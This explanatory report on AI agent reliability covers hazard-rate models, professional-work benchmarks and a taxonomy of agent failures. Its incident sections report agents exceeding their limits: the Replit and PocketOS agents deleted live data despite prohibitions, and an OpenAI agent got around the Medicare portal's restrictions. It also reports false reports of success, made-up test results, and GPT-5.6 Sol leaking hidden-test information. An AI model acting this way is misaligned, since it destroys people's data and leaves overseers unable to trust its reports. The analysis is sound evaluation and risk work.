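Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also implies that the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. Ord estimated this delay at about four years if horizons double every seven months. If they double every four months, it would be about two years.

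When Ord wrote, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. He judged the ratio of 0.25 close enough to the 0.32 predicted by a constant hazard, given the noise in the data. Mythos Preview fits less well. Its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, so a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of at least 5 hours and 9 minutes. The measured value is 3 hours and 6 minutes, which makes the ratio at most 0.19.

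One model's uncertain measurement could not refute the theory, since a true 50% horizon of 9 hours and 38 minutes would fit it exactly. But Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, and the resulting ratios of 0.17 to 0.25 are all below Ord's prediction. OpenAI's figures depart from it in the same way. Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. Under a constant hazard, they would complete about 21% of tasks twice as long, but OpenAI estimates 35%. In both sets of data, success falls more slowly with task length than it would under a constant hazard.

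This makes the 99% horizon, which matters most to a firm that wants to run an agent unsupervised, very hard to estimate. For Mythos Preview, assuming a constant hazard gives about 14 minutes, while fitting a curve like METR's to the two published readings gives about 4 minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. Both estimates are a tiny fraction of 16 hours, so a buyer who hears that an agent "can do two days' work" should ask how often it succeeds at tasks of that length.

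### Whether the hazard falls during a task

If success falls more slowly than a constant hazard predicts, this suggests that agents become less likely to fail as they go on. Ord himself came to this view in February 2026, writing that "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on". A month earlier, Fergus Hamilton had fitted the data with a more flexible Weibull curve, in which a shape parameter of 1 means a constant hazard and a lower value means a falling one. He found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people.

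Zhao (2026) quotes both of them in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* and replies that METR's curves can't support this conclusion. Each point on a curve comes from different tasks, and some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but at every length half of the tasks are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour.

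| Length in human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average for a single run | Average chance that two runs of one task both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 92% | 25% | 58% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 25% |

The single-run averages make the hazard appear to fall only because the tasks differ in difficulty. A single half-life that gave 73% at one hour would give 28% at four hours and 8% at eight, far below the averages in the table. The averages are higher because the agent has failed nearly all of the hard tasks by then, and most of its remaining successes are on easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original essay.

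Repeated runs can distinguish the two explanations. In the table, the chance that two one-hour runs both succeed is 58%, the same as the chance of completing one two-hour run. These chances match at every length, because two runs of equal length expose the agent to as much hazard as one run twice as long. The two-hour run would succeed more often than the pair if the hazard fell during a task, because the second hour would be safer than the first, and less often if the hazard rose.

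Zhao applied this test to METR's public records of individual runs. None of the main analyses found a clearly falling hazard for any model. The five strongest models in METR's older data appeared to have a rising hazard. The newer data are less clear. Three of the five models that allowed the strictest comparison showed a rising hazard, but no leading model did when the analysis included only tasks that people had actually timed.

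A rising hazard would be unsurprising, since an agent's context fills with old results and earlier mistakes during a long run. But the test depends on some strong assumptions. It treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task that continues for another hour, although the longer task may be harder from the start. It also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that repeated runs of a given task are independent. The paper is a preprint by one author, who checked the proofs but used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code.

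Zhao's negative point is the more secure one because it follows from the mathematics alone. METR also has direct evidence that tasks of similar length differ a lot in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A firm therefore has no good reason to relax its checks because an agent has been running for two hours without trouble. Researchers would need to run the same task at several lengths, several times each, to settle the question.

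### Early mistakes and late symptoms

Success rates don't show where a failed run went wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs from start to finish. The runs came from six systems in which several agents work together, and nearly all involved answering questions with web searches, files and code. For each run, they looked for the earliest error that led to the failure and any later evidence against it, and examined how the agents responded.

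In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the median error came only 18% of the way through, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run. In a 50-step run, that would put the error at about step 9 and the visible failure more than 30 steps later. The study counts a failure as visible only when the agents give their final answer or the run ends, which makes the gap look longer but does not affect how early the errors came. In 37 of the 88 runs, the error came before the step that human reviewers had marked as decisive, usually because the plan already contained a false assumption.

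In 42% of the runs, the first error was a wrong decision that an agent made despite having adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a search result or a check it had never carried out. In 11%, an agent misread or ignored results.

The agents often had the information they needed to notice the mistake. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In one run, an agent responsible for checking noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

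Noticing a problem didn't help much either. An agent, tool or checker flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and agents replanned or tried again in 34, but none of these responses fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief, so they got stuck again in a slightly different way.

The study can't show how often agents recover, because it includes only failed runs. When an agent finds and fixes its mistake, the run usually succeeds and never enters the sample. A language model, Claude, annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues have not yet measured how far people would agree with its judgements, although each one points to a step that a reader can check. The collections date from 2025, so the results apply more to older agents than to current ones.

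Agents seem to have become better at recovering from errors. Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by GPT-4, from 2023, and o1, from 2024, by type of failure. GPT-4 repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, and o1 did so in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. Stopping too early is usually safer than repeating a failed payment, but it still leaves the task unfinished.

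### Checkpoints and tests between steps

The harness can test for errors that the agent misses. It can also save checkpoints, which are copies of the work that it can return to if a test fails. Together, tests and checkpoints divide a long task into several short ones, and the agent starts each new part only after the previous one has passed its test.

Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent gets each right with probability 0.99, and the harness runs a test after every ten. If a test fails, the agent returns to the last checkpoint and retries those ten steps once.

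| Arrangement | Chance of completing all 100 steps correctly |
|---|---|
| No tests | 37% |
| Tests catch every error | 91% |
| Tests catch 80% of errors | 76% |
| Tests catch every error, but the agent always repeats its mistake | 37% |

The second attempts add only about ten steps on average, so when tests are good, they raise the success rate with little extra work. Dividing the task without testing the parts would gain nothing, since (0.99^10)^10 is still 0.99^100. The gain also depends heavily on the second attempt being different from the first. In ShellBench it often wasn't, since GPT-6 Astra tended to fail the same tasks each time.

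Wang and colleagues found a similar limit. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agents would probably have made the same mistake again. So after a failed test, the harness should have the agent reconsider the plan as well as the last few actions.

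A test also has to compare the work with something other than the agent's own account of it. According to an annotator in the same study, an independent judge that read the evidence the agents ignored would have addressed 74% of the failures, and checking beliefs against the outside world before acting would have addressed 43%. The annotator considered a rule against storing any fact without its source the most direct remedy in 20 runs, mostly those in which an agent had made something up. Nobody has tested these judgements by rerunning the tasks with the controls in place.

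A useful test for the invoice agent, before it sends each email, is to search the accounts again for a payment and compare the amount and address with the original records. An ordinary script can do most of this. Asking the model whether the email looks right is a weaker test, because the model may have the same wrong date in its context.

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo anything outside the harness. If an agent emails a customer an invoice reminder and is then restored to an earlier checkpoint, it may send the reminder again. Wang and colleagues cite research in which restored agents repeated payments. Conventional software avoids this by giving each request a unique key and refusing to carry out a second request with the same key. An agent may word its second request differently, which would change a key based on the text but not one based on the invoice number and the date of the reminder.

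The firm should also keep the tests where the agent can't read or change them. In one METR task, GPT-5.6 Sol slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. An agent that did this between steps of a real task could pass every checkpoint even though its work was wrong.

Some steps need a stricter order. The invoice agent can search, draft and check as often as it likes, because the firm can discard the results. It should send the emails only after those checks pass, and record each email in the accounts before sending the next. If the run stops after the second customer, a new run can read the accounts and begin with the third.

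## How agents perform on professional work

To test whether agents can do the work of accountants, architects or lawyers, researchers give the agents professional assignments and grade the results. The scores are easy to misread because "work" can mean a task, a deliverable or a job.

A task is one assignment with a clear end, such as listing every invoice more than 30 days overdue. A deliverable is a finished product that a client would accept and pay for, such as a report for the firm's bank on which of those debts the firm will probably recover. A job is a continuing role, such as office manager. The manager who writes the report also decides which late payers to treat gently, handles their complaints, and has to explain herself next year if her forecast was wrong. Most tests measure tasks or deliverables, so even a high score wouldn't show that an agent could replace her.

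### One assignment in four, and rising

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (July 2026) reported that agents could complete only about one in four real work assignments. The figure comes from *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led by the University of California, Berkeley. More than 250 professionals contributed its 1,490 tasks, drawing on projects they had already completed. The tasks cover 55 fields of work that people do mainly on a computer. Samples in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* include laying out a circuit board and computing legal fees from a billing register.

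The agent gets a written description of the task, a virtual computer with the input files and software, and up to five hours to finish. A script then compares its output with the expert's own result, which the agent can't see. If the agent has written instructions for a cutting machine, for example, the script first checks that the cutting tool never collides with anything. A collision sets the score to zero. Otherwise the script measures how closely the finished surface would match the design. The agent passes a task only if it gets full marks.

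In the paper's current version, the best combination of harness and model, Codex with GPT-5.5, passed 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed 38.1% of the easiest group but none of the 38 hardest tasks, and no other combination passed more than one of those. PYMNTS reported higher figures for Codex, 26.2% overall and 8.6% on the hardest tasks.

A run typically cost $3 to $10 and took between tens of minutes and several hours, for work that took experts days. More expensive runs didn't reliably produce better results. Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 cost about four times as much to run as Codex with GPT-5.5 and had a pass rate of 22.0%.

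Agents have improved quickly since then. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 30.6% in July, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), and Claude Opus 5.5 later scored 38.2% on nearly the same set of tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now leads a revised version of the benchmark, which has 122 public tasks, with a score of 45.9%.

Part of that last increase probably comes from the revision. Opus 5.5 scores 43.4% on the new version, 5 points more than on the old one, and GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 34.2% to 42.6%. The best score on comparable tasks probably rose from 24% to about 40% within half a year. The order of the top models means little because Gemini 4 Carbon is only three tasks ahead of the two models tied for second place.

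These scores are also for public tasks, which developers could have used in training. Sun and colleagues keep about 90% of their tasks private to guard against this. Snorkel AI, which publishes the newer scores, helps fund the benchmark.

### Projects that a client would accept

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a benchmark that the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI use to test agents on producing finished work. It has 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, a site where clients hire people for individual jobs. The projects include product designs, animated advertisements and floor plans. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

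Trained reviewers compare the files and decide whether the agent's work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. Three reviewers vote on each project, and Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between them. The automation rate is the share of projects that agents complete to this standard.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent's automation rate was 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. In June 2026 the best rate was 4.17%. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who leads policy research at Scale AI, said then that she "wouldn't expect to see a rapid jump" (Human Resources Director, *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. Fable 5's rate is now 15.8%, or about 38 projects.

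Both the models and the conditions they worked under improved between the launch and the July round. At the launch, agents could spend at most $30 on a project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July they could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also criticised each draft, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. A company could set up its own agents this way, so the higher rate is a fair measure of what agents can do, but not of how much the models alone have improved.

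At these budgets an agent isn't obviously cheaper than a freelancer. If every attempt by Fable 5 used its full $150, each acceptable project would cost $150 / 0.158, or about $950, while the freelancers' projects cost $633 on average. The actual cost is lower, because the Center set a limit it expected relatively few projects to reach. But the $950 estimate also leaves out the time the client would spend finding the one project in six that is usable.

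The reviewers' results also limit how far METR's time horizons apply outside software. On the RLI, agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. In minutes, they can finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music that a skilled musician would write down quickly. A firm therefore can't decide which design or audio projects to give agents by looking at how long those projects take its staff.

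### Why the scores disagree

AI systems did much better on OpenAI's benchmark GDPval than on the RLI when both were new. In GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, experts compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the one they prefer. When the benchmark launched, they preferred the work of the leading model, Claude Opus 4.1, in 47% of cases, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*.

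People graded both benchmarks, so human grading can't explain the gap between 47% on GDPval and 2.5% on the RLI. Windfall Trust points to the difference in instructions. GDPval gives the model a detailed specification of a self-contained task, whereas the RLI uses freelancers' real briefs, which leave out many details. The kind of work matters too. Agents' few early successes on the RLI included written reports and data retrieval, which are closer to ordinary office work than making a 3D model of a ring.

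An expert's preference is still an easier standard to meet than a list of requirements. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks, divided equally between investment banking, law and management consulting. The agent has to produce work such as a financial analysis or a legal memo, and *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) explains that a run passes only if a strict grader accepts it against criteria the agent can't see. Suppose a memo has to meet ten criteria and the agent meets each independently with probability 0.95. The memo would pass only about 60% of the time, even though an expert might well prefer one that failed to a duller one that met all ten criteria.

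Koc and colleagues note that APEX-Agents also reports pass^8, the share of tasks an agent completes in all eight attempts. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt at every task would score 43%.

Strict grading can understate how much useful work an agent does. Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of the Berkeley tasks, but its average score with partial credit is 77.4%, so it earns about 58% of the marks on average on the tasks it fails. Whether that partial work is useful depends on the product, since a half-finished market analysis saves someone a few hours but a half-finished circuit board has to be scrapped.

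AI graders can also be too generous. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched people's verdicts on older models' work. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the 6.25% that people had accepted. For Claude Opus 4.8, it accepted 18.8%, compared with 8.33%.

One floor-plan project shows why it is difficult for an AI to judge this work. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered with the picture was crude and looked nothing like it. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program, and agents are still poor at operating such programs. The AI judge did rank the AI models in roughly the right order, which makes it useful for tracking progress, but it is not useful for deciding whether a client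 would pay.

Test builders often make the requests clearer as well. For *REALCLAWBENCH*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) drew 281 tasks from 76,155 real sessions in which people had used the agent OpenClaw, mainly for files and software. They rewrote each request so that it made sense without the earlier conversation, and dropped tasks that called for subjective judgement. For example, "do the same for the other folder" would become an instruction that specifies the folder and the action. The best of 14 models solved 65.8% of the tasks, with a limit of ten minutes per task.

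Even after this tidying, the tasks are closer to how people use OpenClaw than those in most benchmarks. Their instructions mention an existing project or folder in 38.4% of cases, compared with 16.0% for SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, and zero for GAIA. OpenClaw users are one group, mostly developers, so the comparison doesn't show that GAIA is unrealistic for everyone.

An agent's performance also depends on the files it has to work with. An agent that gets a single correct price list can't pick the wrong one. In a real office, last year's list is often in the same folder under a similar name, and if the agent uses that one, every figure it calculates from the list will be wrong. Koc and colleagues describe two benchmarks that include this kind of problem. AutomationBench plants misleading records in 600 business workflows, and Workspace-Bench includes several old versions of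 some files.

Agents do worse on live websites than on test sites. ClawBench, a benchmark from April 2026, has 153 everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or applying for a job, on 144 real websites. Neurohive's *ClawBench* explains that a browser extension blocks the final request, so the agent never buys the ticket. An AI grader then compares the details the agent was about to send with those a person had entered. The best of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks. Agents had scored 65–75% on earlier benchmarks run in closed test environments, without cookie banners, logins or pages that change from week to week.

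The tasks differ as well as the websites, so live sites don't explain the whole gap. But GPT-5.4 scored only 6.5% on ClawBench, although it had come close to Sonnet 4.6 on the older benchmarks. A buyer comparing the two models' older scores could not have predicted this result. Stronger models have come out since, and the 33.3% is a poor guide to what they can do. Some of the obstacles, such as the puzzles websites use to block programs, also wouldn't affect an agent that connects directly to an airline's booking system.

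### From a test score to a job

Inferring from a test score that an agent could do a job means assuming that the test's tasks resemble the job's, that the job consists mostly of such tasks, and that the agent would work under similar conditions. All three assumptions are shaky, though some lead to overestimates of the agent's ability and others to underestimates.

Researchers test agents on work they can grade. Sun and colleagues would accept a request to reproduce an existing role-playing game but not a request to design a new one, because no script could check the result. But games studios pay designers mainly to invent games. The RLI leaves out projects that require working directly with a client and projects whose success shows only over time, such as improving a website's search ranking. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

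Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents for the research institute Epoch AI. They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

Employees also know things nobody has written down. The office manager knows that one customer always pays after the harvest, and can ask the sales team about a customer she doesn't know. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that tasks designed by experts are easy to control but may leave out some of the back-and-forth of real delegation.

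A few newer tests resemble a real job more closely. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) links professional assignments so that an agent can use what it learned from one in the next. It also describes ClawMark, which spreads work over several days and changes the records between turns. For example, an agent that noted a customer's balance on Monday would have to notice on Tuesday that the customer had paid.

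Other omissions make agents look worse than they would be at work. A benchmark typically gives every agent the same general instructions and no help, whereas a firm can write its own instructions, connect the agent to its own systems and give it only the assignments it does well. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of Claude Code with Opus 4.7. They attributed about three-quarters to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, and concluded that the agent mainly lacked specialist knowledge. For example, agents often improvised a script when the work called for a particular professional program. A firm could correct some of this with a page of instructions. An engineer could also set the order of the steps in advance, as most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had done.

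The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair to agents. RLI reviewers compare the agent's work with a finished deliverable that had passed a check for professional quality. Scale Labs kept only 240 of the 550 projects it collected, partly because some of the others failed this check. If a second freelancer attempted the same brief, a reviewer would surely prefer the original some of the time, so even a competent person would score below 100% on the automation rate.

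The largest omission is supervision. The RLI counts a failed project as saving the client nothing, but a person can often repair a flawed draft. Suppose a project takes a professional ten hours, and she needs one hour to review an agent's draft. If the draft is unacceptable, she either starts again or repairs it in four hours. The table gives her average time per project, including the review:

| Share of drafts that are acceptable | If she redoes the failures | If she repairs the failures |
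|---|---|---|
| 15.8%, as on the RLI | 9.4 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 45.9%, as on the Berkeley tasks | 6.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

In this example, being able to repair drafts matters more than nearly tripling the pass rate. An agent that fails five out of six projects could still halve her workload if its failures were easy to fix. Sehwag similarly describes supervised work in which a 30-minute task might take 10 minutes with an agent's help. The hours in the table are invented, though, and a draft with a hidden error could take longer to repair than the project would take from scratch.

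A firm can test an agent on projects its staff have already finished. It could give the agent the original briefs and files for 20 of them, with the instructions it would use in practice, and time how long an experienced employee takes to make each result acceptable. Twenty projects are too few to estimate a pass rate precisely, but they would include the firm's own messy files and vague briefs, which no public benchmark can include.

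## The ways agents fail

A failure rate doesn't tell a firm what to guard against. If the invoice agent asks a customer for money he doesn't owe, it may have misunderstood its instructions or relied on an old record, and correcting the record won't cure a misunderstanding. Seven common failures would look like this in the invoice task:

| Failure | What the invoice agent does |
|---|---|
| Misread or underspecified goal | Told to chase "old" invoices, it writes to customers who are two days late |
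| Stale or conflicting data | It asks for a payment that arrived yesterday but isn't in the accounts yet |
| False report of success | It reports that three reminders went out, although the mail server rejected one |
| Destructive or irreversible action | It deletes a customer's entry as a duplicate, and the payment history with it |
| Side effect on a connected system | It sends so many emails that the mail provider blocks the whole firm |
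| Acting beyond its authority | It offers a customer a discount for paying today |
| Breakdown between agents | One agent notes that a bill is in dispute, and another sends the reminder anyway |

Some failures that look like the agent's fault start elsewhere. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, sort failures by whether the agent, the system around it or the interaction between them was responsible. If an agent keeps repeating a failed request and ignores the error message, the agent is at fault. If it sends a valid request to an outside service that has changed its format, the user sees much the same string of errors, but the connection to that service needs fixing rather than the agent.

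Li and colleagues collected 1,196 failures from 229 software projects on GitHub and 397 from research papers. The papers mostly describe faults in planning, reasoning and knowledge, while the GitHub reports mostly describe problems with tools, connections and servers. The researchers warn that this difference may reflect which failures get reported in each source rather than how common each failure is. A programmer files a report when a tool returns an error, but may never file one when a bad plan leads to a plausible answer.

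Identifying the source of a failure is also partly a matter of judgement. When two people independently labelled the source of 150 GitHub failures, their agreement was 0.71, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The evidence only runs to mid-2025, so it describes older agents.

### Misunderstood goals and bad records

Every instruction leaves something out, and the model fills the gap with an interpretation that its training makes likely. It could ask the user what a word like "old" means, but the agent loop doesn't require it to. In a mild documented case, some ShellBench attempts chose the right restaurant but didn't name all their source files.

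An agent that understands its goal can still act on an outdated record or choose wrongly between two records that disagree. Correcting the records and running the task again distinguishes these failures from a misunderstood goal. If an agent that wrote to the wrong customers now writes to the right ones, the records caused the error.

In April 2026, conflicting data led to a serious loss at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that a coding agent working on a routine task found that two sets of credentials didn't match. It could have stopped and asked which was right. One failure often leads to another of a different kind, so the discussion of destructive actions below covers what the agent did next.

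### False reports, and the Replit deletion

An agent may report that it finished a job when it didn't. The model generates its closing message the same way it generates any other text, so after a series of tool calls that resembles a finished job, it is likely to write "all tests passed" whether or not any test passed. Unlike an error from stale data, which the agent repeats from something it has read, a false report has no support in anything the agent has read. False reports do more harm than open failures because the user believes the job is done and stops checking for problems.

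The best-known case is from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the project's live database despite a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

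The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. He recovered the data himself. According to Replit's introductory documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback also reverses database changes. The agent also reportedly produced fake data and made-up test results, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry. Its statement about the rollback falsely reported failure rather than success, but was harmful in the same way, because Lemkin could easily have given up on data he was able to restore. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

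When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked in response to empty queries. This answer is not good evidence of what caused the deletion, although Fortune describes it as an admission. The model had no record of a panic. It generated an explanation that suited the conversation, by the same process that had just produced a false statement about the rollback.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation is probably the most valuable of these, because an agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, even if the model ignores an instruction to freeze changes.

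### Destructive actions, and the PocketOS outage

An action is destructive if it removes or overwrites something that people need, and irreversible if nobody can restore what was lost. Neither depends on whether the agent had permission. For example, an agent told by a manager to clear out duplicate files can delete the only good copy without exceeding its instructions.

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's data, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers try out changes. It found mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Its instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for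 them.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single request deleted both the live database and its backups because they were on the same volume. The outage lasted 30 hours.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, as TechSpot reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Railway's interface let one request wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation, and an access token with broad permissions let an agent working in staging reach live storage. Crane had chosen both the agent and the provider, so he isn't a neutral judge of how to divide the blame, but the weaknesses he lists are real. If the backups had been stored elsewhere, the same bad decision would have meant a few hours of work for PocketOS instead of a crisis.

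PocketOS began to rebuild what it could by hand. Within three days Railway recovered the data, apparently in full. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway also extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. Such a delay gives users time to undo deletions that would otherwise be permanent, even if the model itself does not improve.

### Side effects on other systems

An agent can also do damage with an action that is correct for its own task. Futurism relays an account by network engineer Sayali Patil of agents that repair slow connections. In incidents she describes, an agent restarted a server while three other important services were handling a rush of traffic. The restart was a sensible way to fix the slow connection, but it disrupted the other services far more than the original problem had.

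Unlike a destructive action, a restart deletes nothing, and engineers do it every day. This one caused harm because of connections that the agent's context didn't include. Patil doesn't name the company, and nobody else has confirmed the account, but the mechanism is familiar from older technology. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites earlier research on accidents that arise from interactions among controllers even when every component works as designed. Testing the agent on its own, however thoroughly, would not have revealed the problem.

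### Acting beyond authority, and the Medicare portal

Access is what software allows an agent to do, and authority is what people have allowed it to do. PocketOS's agent had access to the storage volume but no authority to delete it. An agent that exceeds its authority may have understood its goal exactly but used means that people had not allowed.

The agent loop makes it easy for a model to treat a prohibition as an obstacle to get around. When a website refuses a request, the model receives the refusal as one more tool result. It may then report that the data aren't available, or it may try another route. Training that rewards finished tasks also rewards getting past obstacles, and the loop returns a prohibition to the model in the same way as an ordinary obstacle, such as a missing address.

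In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked access to certain information, the agent got around the restrictions and retrieved non-public files.

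The direct harm was small. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held aggregate figures on healthcare use, not medical histories or bank details. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Even so, this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

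The delays were more troubling than the stolen statistics:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
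| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach |

Nearly eight weeks passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done, and another four before it told anyone in Australia. The government's systems had not detected the intrusion either. In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that the company's response had not been good enough. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that, according to Kwon, OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if one of them uses the internet in an unexpected way.

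### Incidents in testing and in ordinary use

OpenAI said that the Medicare incident arose in an internal evaluation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. The agent was not for sale, and Information Age reports that it lacked the usual safeguards of public models.

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work, also happened during a test. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, says that OpenAI was measuring the maximum cyber capability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, when the models gained access to the platform. The intrusion lasted days. In *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, iTnews cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face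 was out of danger. The breach led OpenAI to review its past runs, where it found the Medicare incident.

The Replit and PocketOS incidents happened in ordinary use, with released products working on real data. The agents in those incidents misused access they already had, while the agents in the two tests got past barriers that outside organisations had set up. Four incidents can't establish a pattern, but the difference matters to firms that buy agents. They get a released model with its safeguards, so their most pressing risk is likely to be an access token with too many permissions.

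The testing incidents are a warning of what capable models can do when their developers reduce the safeguards, but they don't provide a failure rate for products. The consequences were real even though these were tests, because Services Australia had never agreed to take part in one.

### Breakdowns between cooperating agents

Some deployers divide a task among several agents, such as one that plans, one that searches and one that checks. Each agent's output becomes the next one's input, so an unchecked error can pass through the whole chain. The task can fail even when each agent acts sensibly on what it received. In the dispute example, the agent that wrote the reminder never saw the note, so its email was reasonable given the information it had.

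In the best-known study of these breakdowns, Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined traces, which are records of complete runs. They analysed 150 closely to draw up a list of 14 failure modes. The full collection has more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks, and a language model labelled them. The modes fall into three groups, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* matches with three places to put a check. The examples here follow the short definitions in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026):

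| Group | Examples | Where to put a check |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent ignores its instructions, repeats finished steps or loses track of earlier context | The task and role that each agent receives |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent fails to share information or disregards what another tells it | The handoff from one agent to the next |
| Verification | The agents stop too early, skip the final check or approve a wrong result | The criteria for calling the task finished |

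Many of these failures aren't specific to teams, since a single agent can also repeat steps or stop too early. Adding agents creates new gaps between what one agent knows and what the next receives. Introducing these gaps requires a good reason, because the abstract of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* notes that multi-agent systems often perform only slightly better on popular benchmarks.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures in teams of agents estimating probabilities. One team worked in sequence, and the later agents gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the other team, the agents criticised one another's answers and dropped a correct minority view under pressure to agree.

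Giving several agents the same task and taking the majority answer is a popular remedy, but it helps less when the agents make the same mistakes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes a system of this kind. If three agents each make a mistake 10% of the time, independently of one another, the probability that two or more are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. The error rate for agents that run on the same model is probably between these figures, since GPT-6 Astra tended to fail the same ShellBench tasks repeatedly. Letting the agents talk before they vote can remove any independence they had.

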